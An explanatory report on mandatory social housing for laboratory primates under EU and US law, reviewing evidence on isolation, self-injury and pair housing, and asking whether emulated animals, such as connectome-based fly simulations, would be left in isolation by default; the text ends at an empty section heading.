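# Mandatory social housing for laboratory primates and other social animals, and what it would mean for emulated animals

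## Social housing, single housing and emulated animals

Social housing means keeping a laboratory animal in continuous full contact with at least one compatible companion, usually of the same species. Animals are compatible if they can share an enclosure without serious fighting and neither keeps the other from food, water or shelter. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) makes social housing the default for the animals it covers, except species that live alone in the wild. In the United States, laboratories must address the social needs of their primates, a duty that dates from a 1985 amendment to the Animal Welfare Act. So most social laboratory animals should be living with others, but many are not.

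The best count of socially housed laboratory animals is for primates. *Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates* (2026) reports a survey of 49 facilities in Europe and the United States. Researchers at the Tulane National Biomedical Research Center in Louisiana and at the NC3Rs, a British body that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, conducted it over the winter of 2019–20. Overall, 81% of the primates lived socially. This somewhat overstates how common social housing is in laboratories, because it includes outdoor breeding colonies, where the animals must live together to breed. Among animals indoors, the share was 96% in Britain, 89% in the EU and 65% in the United States, where it had been 64% in 2014. For caged rhesus macaques, the most numerous species in the survey, it was just under half in all three regions. Participation was voluntary,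 so facilities with better practices may be overrepresented, and the data are more than six years old.

### Grades of contact

Laboratories can house an adult rhesus macaque in several ways, listed here from most to least company. In a group, she lives with several other macaques to groom, threaten, avoid and sleep against. In a pair, she lives with one partner day and night. Both of these are social housing. In intermittent pairing, she has a partner for only part of the day or week. In protected contact, she and her neighbour can touch through bars or mesh but cannot enter each other's enclosures. In single housing, she lives alone in a cage and cannot touch other monkeys, though she can see and smell them and usually hear them. In isolation, she cannot see, smell or hear them either.

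The order of the two middle grades is a matter of judgement, since it depends on whether an hour together is worth more than a whole day of touching through mesh. The point at which housing stops being social is also a matter of judgement. *Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates* first lists protected contact and intermittent pairing under "restricted social housing", then counts both as single housing when it calculates percentages. It does this because the *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*, the main American reference standard, treats touch as something to offer singly housed animals. Where the European Union permits single housing, laboratories must also maintain "visual, auditory, olfactory and/or tactile contact", so a macaque who can touch her neighbour's hand may still count as singly housed.

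Other surveys may not follow that convention. A survey that counted protected contact as social housing would report more social housing for the same cages, so its percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how it classified protected contact. The distinction may also suit some species better than others. In research on long-term pairs, rhesus macaques benefited less from protected contact than from full contact, while long-tailed macaques showed no such difference.

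### Which animals the laws reach

The two laws exclude different laboratory animals. The American Animal Welfare Act covers dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and any other warm-blooded animals that the Secretary of Agriculture determines are used for research and certain other purposes. In 2002, Congress wrote into the statute an exclusion for birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* that are bred for research. Since rats and mice far outnumber all other mammals in laboratories, the Act does not cover most of the social mammals that American scientists use. However, laboratories that receive money from the US Public Health Service must follow the *Guide*, which covers all vertebrates, as a condition of their funding.

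The European Union Directive has a wider scope. It covers live non-human vertebrates, including larvae that already feed themselves and mammal foetuses in the last third of their development, and live cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives). It applies when scientists use these animals, or intend to use them, in "procedures", meaning anything that may cause an animal at least as much pain or distress as the insertion of a needle. Legislators included cephalopods because of scientific evidence that they can experience pain and distress, so evidence about suffering has widened this law before.

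| Animal in a laboratory | US Animal Welfare Act | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | covered | covered |
| Mouse bred for research | not covered | covered |
| Zebrafish larva that feeds itself | not covered | covered |
| Octopus | not covered | covered |
| Fruit fly or nematode worm | not covered | not covered |
| Emulated animal of any species | not covered | not covered |

The last row is an inference, since neither text mentions computer reproductions of animals, but it is a straightforward one. The Directive protects live animals, and the "live or dead" dogs in the American statute are physical dogs. European law may even encourage emulation. Under Article 4, member states must ensure that scientists use, wherever possible, a satisfactory method that involves no live animals, and an emulated macaque looks like such a method. On a plain reading, a laboratory that replaced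 a macaque with an emulated one would be doing what the Directive requires, and no housing rule would apply to the emulated macaque.

### What an emulated animal is

An emulated animal is a computer simulation of one animal's brain, detailed enough to reproduce the animal's behaviour and connected to a simulated body in simulated surroundings. To make one, researchers would record the activity of the neurons while the animal is alive, then fix the brain chemically and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, which destroys it. They would photograph the sections and trace every neuron and every synapse (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome. A program then computes, moment by moment, how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. Simulated light and odours drive the sensory neurons, the motor neurons move the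 simulated limbs, and the movement changes what the animal sees and smells next.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a brain does given the same inputs, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can write in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would recall the memory or report that there is none.

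The difference matters for monkeys too. A program trained on enough video could produce a convincing picture of a frightened macaque without anything inside it that functions as fear does in the monkey. An emulation would have to reproduce what happens in the monkey's brain when she is afraid and, presumably, when she is alone. Whether the emulation would feel anything is a further question, and Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly set aside consciousness and ethics.

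### How close the field is

No one has yet built an emulated animal in this full sense. When Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, no model scored highly on all of them, and some features were missing from every model. Serious progress was limited to small animals: the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the larval zebrafish and, most of all, the fruit fly.

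In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems drew a good deal of attention with a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom off simulated dust and then eats. The Decoder covered it under the headline *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more limited. The brain is an existing model of about 140,000 neurons, each a simple unit that adds up incoming signals, gradually loses them and fires when the total passes a threshold. Separate controllers, trained to imitate a fly's gait, produce the walking. The brain steers these controllers through a handful of descending neurons, out of more than 1,000 that carry signals from a real fly's brain towards its body, and the team chose some of the settings for this link by hand. Eon calls the activity in the visual system "decorative"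 for now because it barely affects what the fly does.

An October 2026 model relies more on the wiring itself. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the connectome of one adult female fly's brain and nerve cord as a network of 172,433 neurons, without tuning any parameters. They put the network into a simulated body and released it in nine arenas that held 32 odour sources behind walls. The simulated fly reached 95% of the sources. It reached 18% when the team shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of connections and whether they excite or inhibit, and 2% when they replayed its leg commands with the senses switched off. The navigation therefore depends on both the measured wiring and sensory feedback, which is a stronger result than a video of a fly walking to a banana.

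The same work shows how much a connectome leaves out. Of 15 nerve pathways with a known function in the living fly, only seven passed the team's tests outright. In the simulation, an odour activated 68% of the cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers reduced one class of connections to 15% of its strength. Stronger signals to the legs on one side turned the virtual fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. *The cyborg fly* (November 2026) cites several simulations of the fly's whole nervous system by other groups from the same year, one subtitled "behaviours that emerge from the connectome, and behaviours that do not".

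Simulations of mammal brains are larger than the fly models but less like the real animal's brain. In November 2025 Dueweke (2025) announced, for the Allen Institute in Seattle, a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. Its neurons are far more detailed than those in the fly models. But the cortex is only part of a mouse's brain, and the model ran in a resting state, according to a caption in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Its wiring also cannot be that of any particular mouse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed by 2025 was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain.

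At the scale of a human brain, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They took the wiring from magnetic resonance scans, which are much too coarse to show a synapse. To save memory, the program regenerates synapses as it runs instead of storing them. The simulation is an achievement in computing, but it is very little evidence of how near anyone is to emulating a person or a macaque.

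Most of these models omit neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes the state of whole circuits and bears directly on social life. Eon Systems lists hunger, arousal, mating state, hormones and learning among the things its fly largely lacks. In several monkey species, the hormone oxytocin is associated with friendly social behaviour. A model without such chemistry might navigate an arena very well and still contain nothing that a companion could change. Whether an emulated animal needs company is therefore probably not a useful question for the models of 2026, but it does matter for the more faithful emulations that researchers are trying to build.

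### Alone by default

The question is worth asking early because of how people run such models. An emulation needs a brain, a body and a world, and the world contains only what somebody has put there. Eon's demonstration contains food, taste cues, dust and a single fly. Minnick and colleagues describe twenty flies, but all twenty have the same female's wiring, with different random inputs and starting conditions. They report 180 runs, which matches twenty flies run separately in each of nine arenas, so it seems that no fly ever met another.

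Giving an emulated animal a companion would require a second emulation and a shared world in which each animal looks, smells and sounds right to the other. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating one mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest single graphics processor held in 2025, and a second mouse would double that. In a laboratory, somebody has to put a monkey in a cage by herself, and in many cases has to justify it, but an emulated animal is alone by default because running the program once produces only one animal.

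In the terms set out above, that animal would be in isolation, the most harmful grade for living social animals. A singly housed macaque can still see, hear and smell other monkeys, and the European Union requires laboratories to preserve some contact of that kind even when they have permission to keep an animal alone. An emulated macaque in an otherwise empty simulated room would have none. The 2019–20 survey did not cover isolation of this kind. If the emulation were faithful, it would begin that life with the brain of an animal that may have had companions until it died.

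## What isolation does to social animals and what a companion changes

The best-known evidence about the effects of isolation on social animals comes from experiments on infant rhesus macaques, which the American psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues first described in the early 1960s. Isolation harmed the monkeys severely, and people still cite the experiments in arguments about housing. But a laboratory monkey who lives alone today is usually in a room with other monkeys, and she may have grown up with her mother. The evidence about monkeys like her, from colony records and trials of pair housing, is more mixed.

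### Infants raised alone

Harlow's group raised monkeys alone from birth in one of two ways. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* defines total isolation as having no contact of any kind with the mother or any other monkey. This lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months, according to the online encyclopedia Bionity. In what researchers called partial isolation, monkeys were housed singly from birth but could see and hear other monkeys.

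McKinney, Suomi and Harlow (1975), in *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates*, described monkeys that had spent their first six to 12 months in total isolation. After release, they explored little and hardly ever groomed or played. They spent most of their time clasping themselves, rocking, huddling and sucking on their own bodies. Normal sexual behaviour was almost absent. When researchers artificially inseminated isolated females, the mothers typically ignored their infants or were brutal to them. Some isolated monkeys attacked newborns, which socially normal monkeys rarely do, and some attacked dominant adult males, which is dangerous. Rise for Animals, a group that campaigns against animal research, quotes Harlow as writing that 12 months of isolation "almost obliterated the animals socially", and reports that one monkey stopped eating after release and died.

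Nobody knew why isolation had these effects. The infants' sensory systems might have wasted away, some part of the brain might have failed to mature without the right input, or the infants might have missed experiences they needed in order to learn. Researchers ruled out a fourth explanation, that the damage came from the shock of leaving a bare chamber for a busy world. They got some infants used to the test surroundings during isolation, and these monkeys were about as socially incompetent as the others.

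For years researchers thought the damage from isolation was permanent, because ordinary contact with monkeys of the same age did not repair it. Harlow's group then tried younger companions, introducing monkeys who had spent six months in isolation to normal three-month-old females for two hours a day. Each isolated monkey met one younger monkey in a cage three days a week, and they met in groups of four in a playroom on two other days. At first the isolated monkeys huddled in a corner, and the younger ones came over and clung to them. Within a week, the isolated monkeys in the cages were clinging back. Within two weeks they were also returning play, and by the age of one year they explored, moved and played almost exactly as their companions did. The right company can therefore undo much of the harm, at least in young monkeys.

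We can infer little from these findings about an adult who lives alone within sight of others. McKinney and colleagues reported that the effects were worst when isolation was total, began at birth and lasted at least six months, and that changing any one of these conditions made the effects milder or less lasting. An adult in single housing differs on the first two. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, isolating monkeys after 18 months of age had no such consequences. Infants need more than the sight and sound of other monkeys, however. Bionity lists blank staring, repetitive circling and self-mutilation among monkeys raised in partial isolation. A laboratory monkey taken from her mother at birth and raised without companions is much closer to Harlow's infants than an adult moved to a single cage is.

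The effects of isolation also depend on age in rats. *Management of Animal Care and Use Programs in Research, Education, and Testing* (2018), a handbook edited by Weichbrod, Thompson and Norton, notes that laboratories typically house young rodents with their littermates. To study the effects of living alone, researchers separate some rats at weaning. They call this isolation rearing, but it is another form of single housing because the rats can usually still smell and hear others. These rats typically become overactive in unfamiliar places and tend to show weaker prepulse inhibition, the normal reduction in startle when a faint sound comes just before a loud one. Rats that start living alone as adults generally do not show the startle deficit.

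### Self-biting and time spent alone

Some laboratory monkeys bite their own arms and legs, occasionally badly enough to need a vet. Novak and Meyer reviewed the research on this behaviour, much of it their own, in *A Rhesus Monkey Model of Non-suicidal Self-Injury* (2021). At the facility they studied most closely, 11% of the monkeys had injured themselves this badly at some point. These monkeys averaged about two serious wounds in five years, but they bit themselves every day, usually leaving only small cuts or scrapes.

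The researchers compared the records of 362 monkeys with similar housing. Some had at least one self-inflicted wound that had needed a vet, and the others had none. For adults, the odds of self-injury rose with the time they had lived alone for research and with the number of procedures that involved restraint and sedation, such as blood draws. Monkeys who later injured themselves had left their social group at an average age of 14 months, compared with 36 months for the others. The biggest risk factor was early life. In one study, for every mother-reared monkey who developed the behaviour, there were 14 whom staff had taken from their mothers at birth and raised in a nursery.

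*Molecular Pathways, Neural Circuits and Emerging Therapies for Self-Injurious Behaviour* lists the age at which a monkey first lives alone, and the share of its first 48 months spent alone, among the risk factors for self-injury. In a study of pigtailed macaques abstracted in the bibliography *Abnormal Behavior*, stereotypy (repeated movement without obvious purpose, such as pacing or circling) increased with time in single housing but was unrelated to how the monkeys had been reared. Self-directed behaviour such as self-biting may therefore have a different origin from pacing.

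These studies do not prove that living alone causes self-biting, and Novak and Meyer say their method cannot establish strict causes. Monkeys in invasive experiments probably spend more time alone and also give more blood, so the two risks are hard to separate. The monkeys may also have differed before they lived alone. Novak and Meyer found that monkeys who injured themselves were more aggressive and less friendly than the others, and staff may well be more likely to house an aggressive monkey alone. Temperament seems to matter for stereotypy too. *Risk factors for stereotypic behavior and self-biting in rhesus macaques* (Gottlieb, Capitanio and McCowan, 2013) found more of it in monkeys who were less gentle and who reacted more actively to a human stranger. *Early rearing interacts with temperament and housing* (Vandeleest, McCowan and Capitanio, 2011) reports that some monkeys behave abnormally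 without any of the known risk factors.

The evidence can also be thinner than a paper's abstract suggests. Rommeck, Anderson and colleagues (2009), in *Risk Factors and Remediation of Self-Injurious and Self-Abuse Behavior in Rhesus Macaques*, studied 231 adults at a primate centre in California. The abstract lists single housing and time spent in it among the risk factors that the study confirmed, but the results give no figure for either. In the paper's breakdown of its subjects, 73 of the 132 monkeys who abused themselves lived alone, and so did 54 of the 99 others, which is 55% of each group.

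These raw counts ignore sex and upbringing, and they record where the monkeys were living at the time, not how long they had lived alone. Staff may also have paired some self-biters as a treatment, which would hide a real effect. The counts make the link less secure than it looks in the abstract, but they do not show that single housing is harmless.

Rommeck and colleagues found a much clearer pattern among the monkeys who already abused themselves. Among those raised indoors by their mothers, monkeys who had a partner, either all the time or for about seven hours a day, abused themselves 90% less than monkeys who lived alone. Among nursery-reared monkeys, having a partner made no significant difference. A companion in adulthood may not make up for a lack of company in infancy. Or staff may have given partners to monkeys who were easier to pair and were already doing better. Partners were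 not assigned at random, so the results fit either explanation.

Toys and puzzles do not seem to be an adequate substitute for companions. In the same study, the self-abusing monkeys showed less abnormal behaviour overall while using chew toys, mirrors or foraging devices, but no less self-abuse. Novak and Meyer describe similar results from other facilities, where puzzle feeders and larger play cages did not change the rate of biting. Companions reduced biting in some monkeys.

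Self-injury has become rarer among laboratory monkeys. Novak and Meyer put it at 11 to 15% of monkeys in early surveys of large American facilities and at 1 to 5% more recently, and they credit changes in how facilities manage their colonies. Many things changed at once, so the decline is weak evidence about the effect of companions in particular. Horton (2026) still described the causes as "not well understood" in *Euthanasia of a macaque with self-injurious behavior in a visual neuroscience laboratory*, a July report on a healthy five-year-old macaque. A laboratory killed the monkey 11 days after the self-injury began, although the behaviour was rated as mild and took up about 0.5% of the time.

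### Adults who lose their companions

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by observing monkeys as they move from a group to a single cage. In *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys*, males who moved from large outdoor enclosures to individual indoor cages showed depressive-like behavior throughout the two weeks of observation. But these monkeys also lost the outdoors, most of their space and their familiar surroundings. To separate out the effect of company, researchers need to compare them with monkeys who make the same move with a partner.

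*Recognising depression in non-human primates* describes two studies that compared monkeys housed alone with monkeys housed in pairs. In one, 24 macaques were moved from a large outdoor group to indoor cages, half alone and half with a partner they got on with. They spent eight days indoors, two weeks back in their group, and then another eight days in the same indoor arrangement. During the first indoor stay, the lone monkeys slept less than the paired ones but did not hunch more or move less. During the second, they hunched more and were less active, but their sleep did not differ. The other study followed 40 adult males for four weeks after a move, 20 alone and 20 in pairs. The lone males hunched significantly more than the paired males, and 55% of the lone males showed the behaviour.

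Researchers treat hunching as a sign of depression, so these results suggest that adults do miss their companions. But the harm was far milder than what Harlow's infants suffered. The review concluded that no monkey in the first study met its criteria for a diagnosis of depression, because the lone monkeys showed at most two signs for less than two weeks. Results from eight days can't show what happens after five years.

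These studies all infer how a monkey feels from its behaviour, and some of the behaviours they might count are poor guides. Pacing is a common stereotypy, but *Pacing behaviour in laboratory macaques is an unreliable indicator of acute stress* reached the conclusion in its title from a study of 13 male rhesus macaques. A monkey can also be badly off without behaving abnormally. The US Department of Agriculture, which enforces the Animal Welfare Act, took this view in its *Final Report on Environmental Enhancement* (1999), which said that psychological well-being "is not merely the absence of behavioral pathology and abnormality". According to the report, a companion also provides novelty, stimulation of several senses, mental challenge and some control over events. Most trials measure these only indirectly, if at all.

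### Trials of pair housing

The most direct way to test what a companion changes is to give a partner to a monkey who lives alone. *Benefits of pair housing are consistent across a diverse population of rhesus macaques* (2012) describes such a test with 46 adult females and 18 adult males at two American primate centres. Researchers observed each monkey alone for four to eight hours, took three blood samples, introduced the partners, and repeated the measurements at least four weeks later.

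Abnormal behaviour fell by 54% in females and 18% in males. Behaviour associated with anxiety fell by 35% in females and 41% in males, and both sexes moved around more. Male and female monkeys each spent about 12% of the observations in friendly contact and 0.5% or less in hostile behaviour. The benefit did not differ detectably by sex, age, time previously spent alone, history of self-injury, dominance rank, or how friendly or hostile the pair was.

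This trial is fairly good evidence that most monkeys who live alone would behave more normally with a partner, including males and monkeys who have lived alone for a long time. But every monkey was alone first and paired later, and the abstract mentions no group that stayed alone throughout, so getting used to the observers could account for some of the improvement. Also, partners who fought badly in the first weeks had presumably been separated by the second round of measurements. If so, the trial measured the value of a compatible partner and left out the harm from failed pairings.

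The stress hormone cortisol did not change. That could mean that the monkeys were no less stressed, but blood samples are a weak test of long-term stress. Novak and Meyer explain that cortisol in blood reflects the last few minutes, while cortisol in hair reflects months. Monkeys who injured themselves had a smaller rise in blood cortisol than healthy monkeys when people caught them and took a sample, but they had more cortisol in their hair.

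Evidence on the immune system is harder to interpret. *Refinements in Clinical and Behavioral Management for Macaques on Infectious Disease Protocols* reports that paired macaques have different immune responses from macaques who live alone, but this doesn't necessarily mean the paired animals are healthier. The difference still gives scientists a reason to care about housing, even if they care little about welfare, because a treatment tested on monkeys who live alone might work differently in monkeys with companions.

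According to the same review, paired macaques show less abnormal behaviour and fewer signs of anxiety than lone ones during stressful events. Researchers call this calming effect social buffering. It probably does not hold for every threat. In *Social housing status impacts rhesus monkeys’ affective responding*, adult monkeys that lived alone seemed less frightened than those with some social contact. They took food from beside threatening objects faster and more often. They also reacted less to an unfamiliar person near the cage in three of the four conditions, but most strongly of all in the fourth, where the person stood close and stared.

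These results suggest that living alone changes how monkeys respond to threats, which is more plausible than that it makes them happier. It seems to dull some reactions and sharpen others. Similarly, Novak and Meyer found that monkeys who injured themselves were less anxious than healthy monkeys in front of a stranger. Low anxiety in a test like this is therefore not good evidence that a monkey is doing well.

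### Touching through bars

Laboratories sometimes cannot keep two monkeys together all day, for instance when an experiment requires them to eat separately. *Comparing options for pair housing rhesus macaques using behavioral welfare measures* (Baker, Bloomsmith and Oettinger, 2014) tested three kinds of paired housing on 32 females and 16 males. The researchers observed the monkeys alone, then with a partner in each kind of housing, in varying order. Because each pair tried every arrangement, differences between pairs cannot explain the results. The table gives the changes relative to single housing.

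| Measure | Continuous full contact | Intermittent pairing | Protected contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour, females | lower | lower | tended to be lower |
| Abnormal behaviour, males | no reduction | no reduction | no reduction |
| Anxiety-related behaviour, both sexes | lower | lower | no reduction |

Monkeys of both sexes were also less friendly to each other through a barrier than when they shared a cage. On these measures, part-time company is about as good as full-time company, and touching through bars is only a little better than living alone. The males' result conflicts with the 2012 trial, where males showed somewhat less abnormal behaviour with a partner, so this benefit for males seems small or unreliable.

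Part-time pairing may look better in such trials than it is, if observers watch the monkeys mostly while they are together. At the California centre where Rommeck and colleagues worked, partners on this schedule usually came together by eight in the morning and were apart again by three in the afternoon. Paired female rhesus macaques strongly prefer to stay close to their partner, especially overnight, so these observers would miss the hours when a companion may matter most.

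Baker, Crockett and colleagues (2012) found in *Pair housing for female longtailed and rhesus macaques in the laboratory* that the effects of a barrier between partners differed by species. They observed 12 pairs of female long-tailed macaques and seven pairs of female rhesus macaques, first with a barrier and then without one. Across both species combined, the barrier was associated with less grooming of the partner, more self-grooming, and more abnormal and tense behaviour. In separate analyses of each species, the differences in abnormal and tense behaviour were significant only in rhesus macaques. They concluded that laboratories should weigh the convenience of a barrier against its harm to rhesus females, but need not do so for long-tailed females.

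There were more long-tailed pairs than rhesus pairs, so a small sample is not an obvious reason for the missing effect. But all the long-tailed macaques lived at a centre in Washington State and all the rhesus macaques at one in Louisiana. The centres may have differed in their cages, barriers or routines, and the study cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of species. All the pairs began with the barrier, so some of the improvement could have come from partners getting to know each other.

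Other studies support each half of the comparison. *Comparing the relative benefits of grooming-contact and full-contact pairing* (Lee, Thom and colleagues, 2012) compared contact through widely spaced bars with full contact in female long-tailed macaques. Abnormal and tense behaviour did not differ significantly, and partners who were free to share a cage did so only about half the time. But the comparison of the two species seems to have used some of the same data, so this is not independent confirmation. *The relationship between environmental enrichment, temperament, and stereotypy in captive rhesus macaques* (Gottlieb, Maier and Coleman, 2013) also found evidence that contact through bars may not be equivalent to full contact. It is reasonable to believe that rhesus macaques need more than touch through a barrier, but less certain that such touch is enough for long-tailed macaques.

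### Wounds and bad matches

A companion can also injure a monkey. *Sex differences in compatibility of pair-housed adult longtailed macaques* (Crockett, Bowers and Bowden, 1994) reports that seven of 15 male pairs had to be separated because of fighting and wounds, while none of the female pairs did. However, the conditions were unusually bad. The partners had seen each other beforehand, but nobody had checked that they had settled which of them was dominant. The researchers then separated them for 17 hours every day for 23 days, so each pair had to meet again daily. The study gives good reason to take care when pairing males, but it is a poor guide to how they behave when staff introduce them well.

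Age and history matter too. *Social Housing of Previously Single-Caged Adult Male Cynomolgus Macaques (Macaca fascicularis)* describes attempts to house male long-tailed macaques (also called cynomolgus macaques) together after they had lived alone. Seven young adults formed a group with almost no serious aggression. Males over 15 years old, who had lived alone for most of their lives, injured each other when grouped. The researchers tried various combinations, taking account of temperament and dominance, and found that the old males did best in pairs or threes. So even monkeys who have been alone for many years can live with others, but someone has to watch them closely and have other housing ready if a match fails.

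Serious trouble appears to be uncommon once a pair of rhesus macaques has settled. *Predictors of Long-Term Social Compatibility in Rhesus Macaques Housed in Research Settings* (2021) draws on records of established pairs that staff eventually separated, 80 because the partners no longer got along and 1,143 for other reasons, such as research or health needs. Incompatibility therefore caused about one separation in 15. This figure excludes pairs that failed during introduction, so the risk for two strangers is higher.

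The 2012 pair-housing trial tested whether living with a partner constantly stresses low-ranking monkeys and found no sign that it does. Subordinate monkeys benefited as much as dominant ones, and their cortisol was no different. But blood cortisol is a weak measure here as well, and the monkeys in the trial rarely fought with their partners. In rhesus macaques, researchers have linked a physiological measure of stress to the combination of part-time pairing and a bad relationship with the partner. A pair can avoid wounds and still be a bad match, particularly if the subordinate cannot get away from the other monkey.

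To help predict which monkeys will get along, primate facilities generally introduce partners in steps, from sight alone to touch through a barrier to full contact, and watch how they behave. In the 2019–20 survey, *Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates*, more than three quarters of facilities used information about compatibility from suppliers and let partners see each other or touch through a barrier first. Slightly fewer waited to see friendly behaviour, such as grooming, before removing the barrier.

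Grooming through the bars is a popular, intuitive sign of a good match, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The study of long-term pairs tested eight possible predictors, including sex, age, weight, familiarity and changes of room, but not grooming. In the 2012 trial, how friendly two partners were did not affect how much either gained from the pairing. Temperament may be more useful. *Temperament Predicts the Quality of Social Interactions in Captive Female Rhesus Macaques* followed 20 pairs of females whose temperaments had been assessed in infancy, years before they met. But even if temperament predicts how well two monkeys interact, it may not predict whether they will still be living together safely in five years, so staff have to keep watching them.

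## The American duty to promote primates' psychological well-being

In December 1985, more than twenty years after Harlow's group began publishing its work on isolated infant monkeys, Congress amended the Animal Welfare Act. It told the Secretary of Agriculture to set "minimum requirements" for, among other things, "a physical environment adequate to promote the psychological well-being of primates". Congress did not mention companions, groups or social needs. Whether American law requires laboratories to give monkeys company has since depended on how officials and judges interpret that phrase.

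Most of the statute's wording can be read in more than one way. Congress did not define psychological well-being, and the Department of Agriculture, which had to write the rules, later conceded that it "does not lend itself to precise definition". Promoting well-being could mean securing it or only improving it a little. A minimum requirement could be a measurement, such as the floor area of a cage, or an instruction to have a policy. It is also unclear whether another monkey is part of a "physical environment". The members of Congress who settled the final text seem to have been thinking of equipment, since they described the aim as "adequate space equipped with devices for exercise", as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Glickman* (2000), the leading court decision on the subject.

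Congress barred the department from interfering with the design or performance of research, so any housing rule would need to allow exceptions for approved experiments.

### The proposal to require company

The department's original proposal, a draft of March 1989, would have required facilities to house primates "whenever possible" in pairs, families or other groups with compatible members of their own or another primate species. The department wrote that primates "require contact with other nonhuman primates for their psychological well-being" and that scientists regarded social deprivation as debilitating to social animals.

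The draft would have let a laboratory house a monkey alone only if it had no compatible partner for her, if company would endanger her health or safety, or if the animal care committee had approved an experiment that required her to live alone.

The department received 10,686 timely comments on the draft. The University of Chicago warned that group housing could increase injuries and spread respiratory and intestinal disease, and said it had recently caused an outbreak of simian AIDS. Even in compatible groups, it wrote, monkeys threaten, chase and wound each other, pull hair, and drive subordinates away from food, water and shelter. The American Psychological Association had already pointed out how much primates differ. Some live in troops of 50 to 100 or more, others in groups of 10 to 20, and others in pairs or almost alone. The law covers more than 240 species, from marmosets that weigh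 less than half a pound to gorillas that weigh up to 500 pounds.

These were reasonable objections to putting every primate in a group, but they were weaker against the draft, which allowed pairs and required only that the animals be compatible. In the pair-housing trials described above, rhesus macaques who had settled with a partner rarely fought.

### Why the department changed its mind

In August 1990 the department published a revised proposal without the requirement to house primates together. It issued the final rule in February 1991, with a long explanation in the Federal Register (1991), the American government's official journal. The revised proposal had drawn 11,932 comments: 10,051 from the general public, 1,372 from the research community and 509 from dealers and exhibitors.

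Much of the disagreement was about how specific the rule should be. An engineering standard specifies a measurable feature. The 1991 rules contain several, such as a minimum cage height of 84 inches for the heaviest primates. A performance standard specifies an outcome and lets the facility decide how to reach it. Critics of engineering standards argued that they go out of date, suit some facilities badly and override professional judgement. Others argued that performance standards leave loopholes that Congress had amended the law to close.

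The department set specific requirements where animals' needs were similar and stated a goal where animals and circumstances varied a lot. It put social life in the second category, arguing that a uniform rule on grouping might harm some animals because species and individuals differ. It had also cited commenters' fears that grouping would increase noise and fighting.

The Act requires the department to consult the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent body of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American animal research. An NIH representative worked closely with the department and gave HHS's position on everything that affected researchers. Many commenters complained that other agencies were weakening the rules. The department denied this and said that it judged the rules' strength by how well they protected animals. It is hard to tell how much the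 consultation mattered, because the department also cited a report in which members of Congress had asked it to use performance standards, provided that these kept a minimal level of care and did not make the law unenforceable.

The department's replies to critics weaken its case for dropping the requirement. It told commenters who feared fighting that primates must be compatible before they share a cage, and it answered fears of infection by citing the isolation of sick animals. It thought that training and suitable cages could protect staff, and that some extra staffing "would not be unreasonable". If safeguards like these made group housing manageable under the final rule, they would also have done so under the 1989 draft, which already required compatible partners and made allowance for health and safety.

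The department's best remaining reason is that species differ. But the final rule applies its social provision only to species known to live in groups in nature, and a requirement to house animals together could have exempted solitary species in the same way. The department is also right that individuals vary, but an exception can handle that too.

The department did consider company important. It rejected the claims that monkeys benefit from being caged alone for life and that living apart from other primates does them no psychological harm, and it refused to exempt experiments lasting less than a year. It wrote that group housing generally "promotes psychological well-being more assuredly than does individual housing", and that it expected facilities to meet social needs mainly this way. But it turned down requests to require that infants stay with their mothers for two to four years, because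 it did not consider this practical in every case. Given later evidence that nursery rearing is the biggest risk factor for self-injury, this refusal may have harmed monkeys as much as the loss of the grouping requirement did.

### What the rule requires

The rule is section 3.81 of title 9 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Environment enhancement to promote psychological well-being* (2014). It applies to laboratories, dealers, and exhibitors, including zoos. Each must "develop, document, and follow" its own plan for improving its primates' surroundings, and must show the plan to the department on request.

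The plan must cover several subjects, including the physical environment, for which the rule's examples include perches, swings, mirrors, varied food and puzzles that make animals work for food. It must also provide special attention for infants, animals in distress, great apes over 110 pounds and some others. The plan must address restraint devices too, which the rule limits quite strictly. A monkey who must be restrained for more than 12 hours must get at least one continuous hour a day out of the device, unless the animal care committee has approved an experiment that requires continuous restraint.

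The plan must include "specific provisions to address the social needs" of species that live in groups in nature. The rule does not list those provisions, but they must follow "currently accepted professional standards, as cited in appropriate professional journals or reference guides", and the direction of the facility's attending veterinarian. The plan may make exceptions, for instance for aggressive or infectious animals, and the veterinarian or the animal care committee can exempt individual animals.

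The strongest social requirement in the American rule is a ban on isolation. Monkeys who live alone must be able to see and hear primates of their own or a compatible species, unless the veterinarian determines that this would endanger the individual animal.

### A duty to plan

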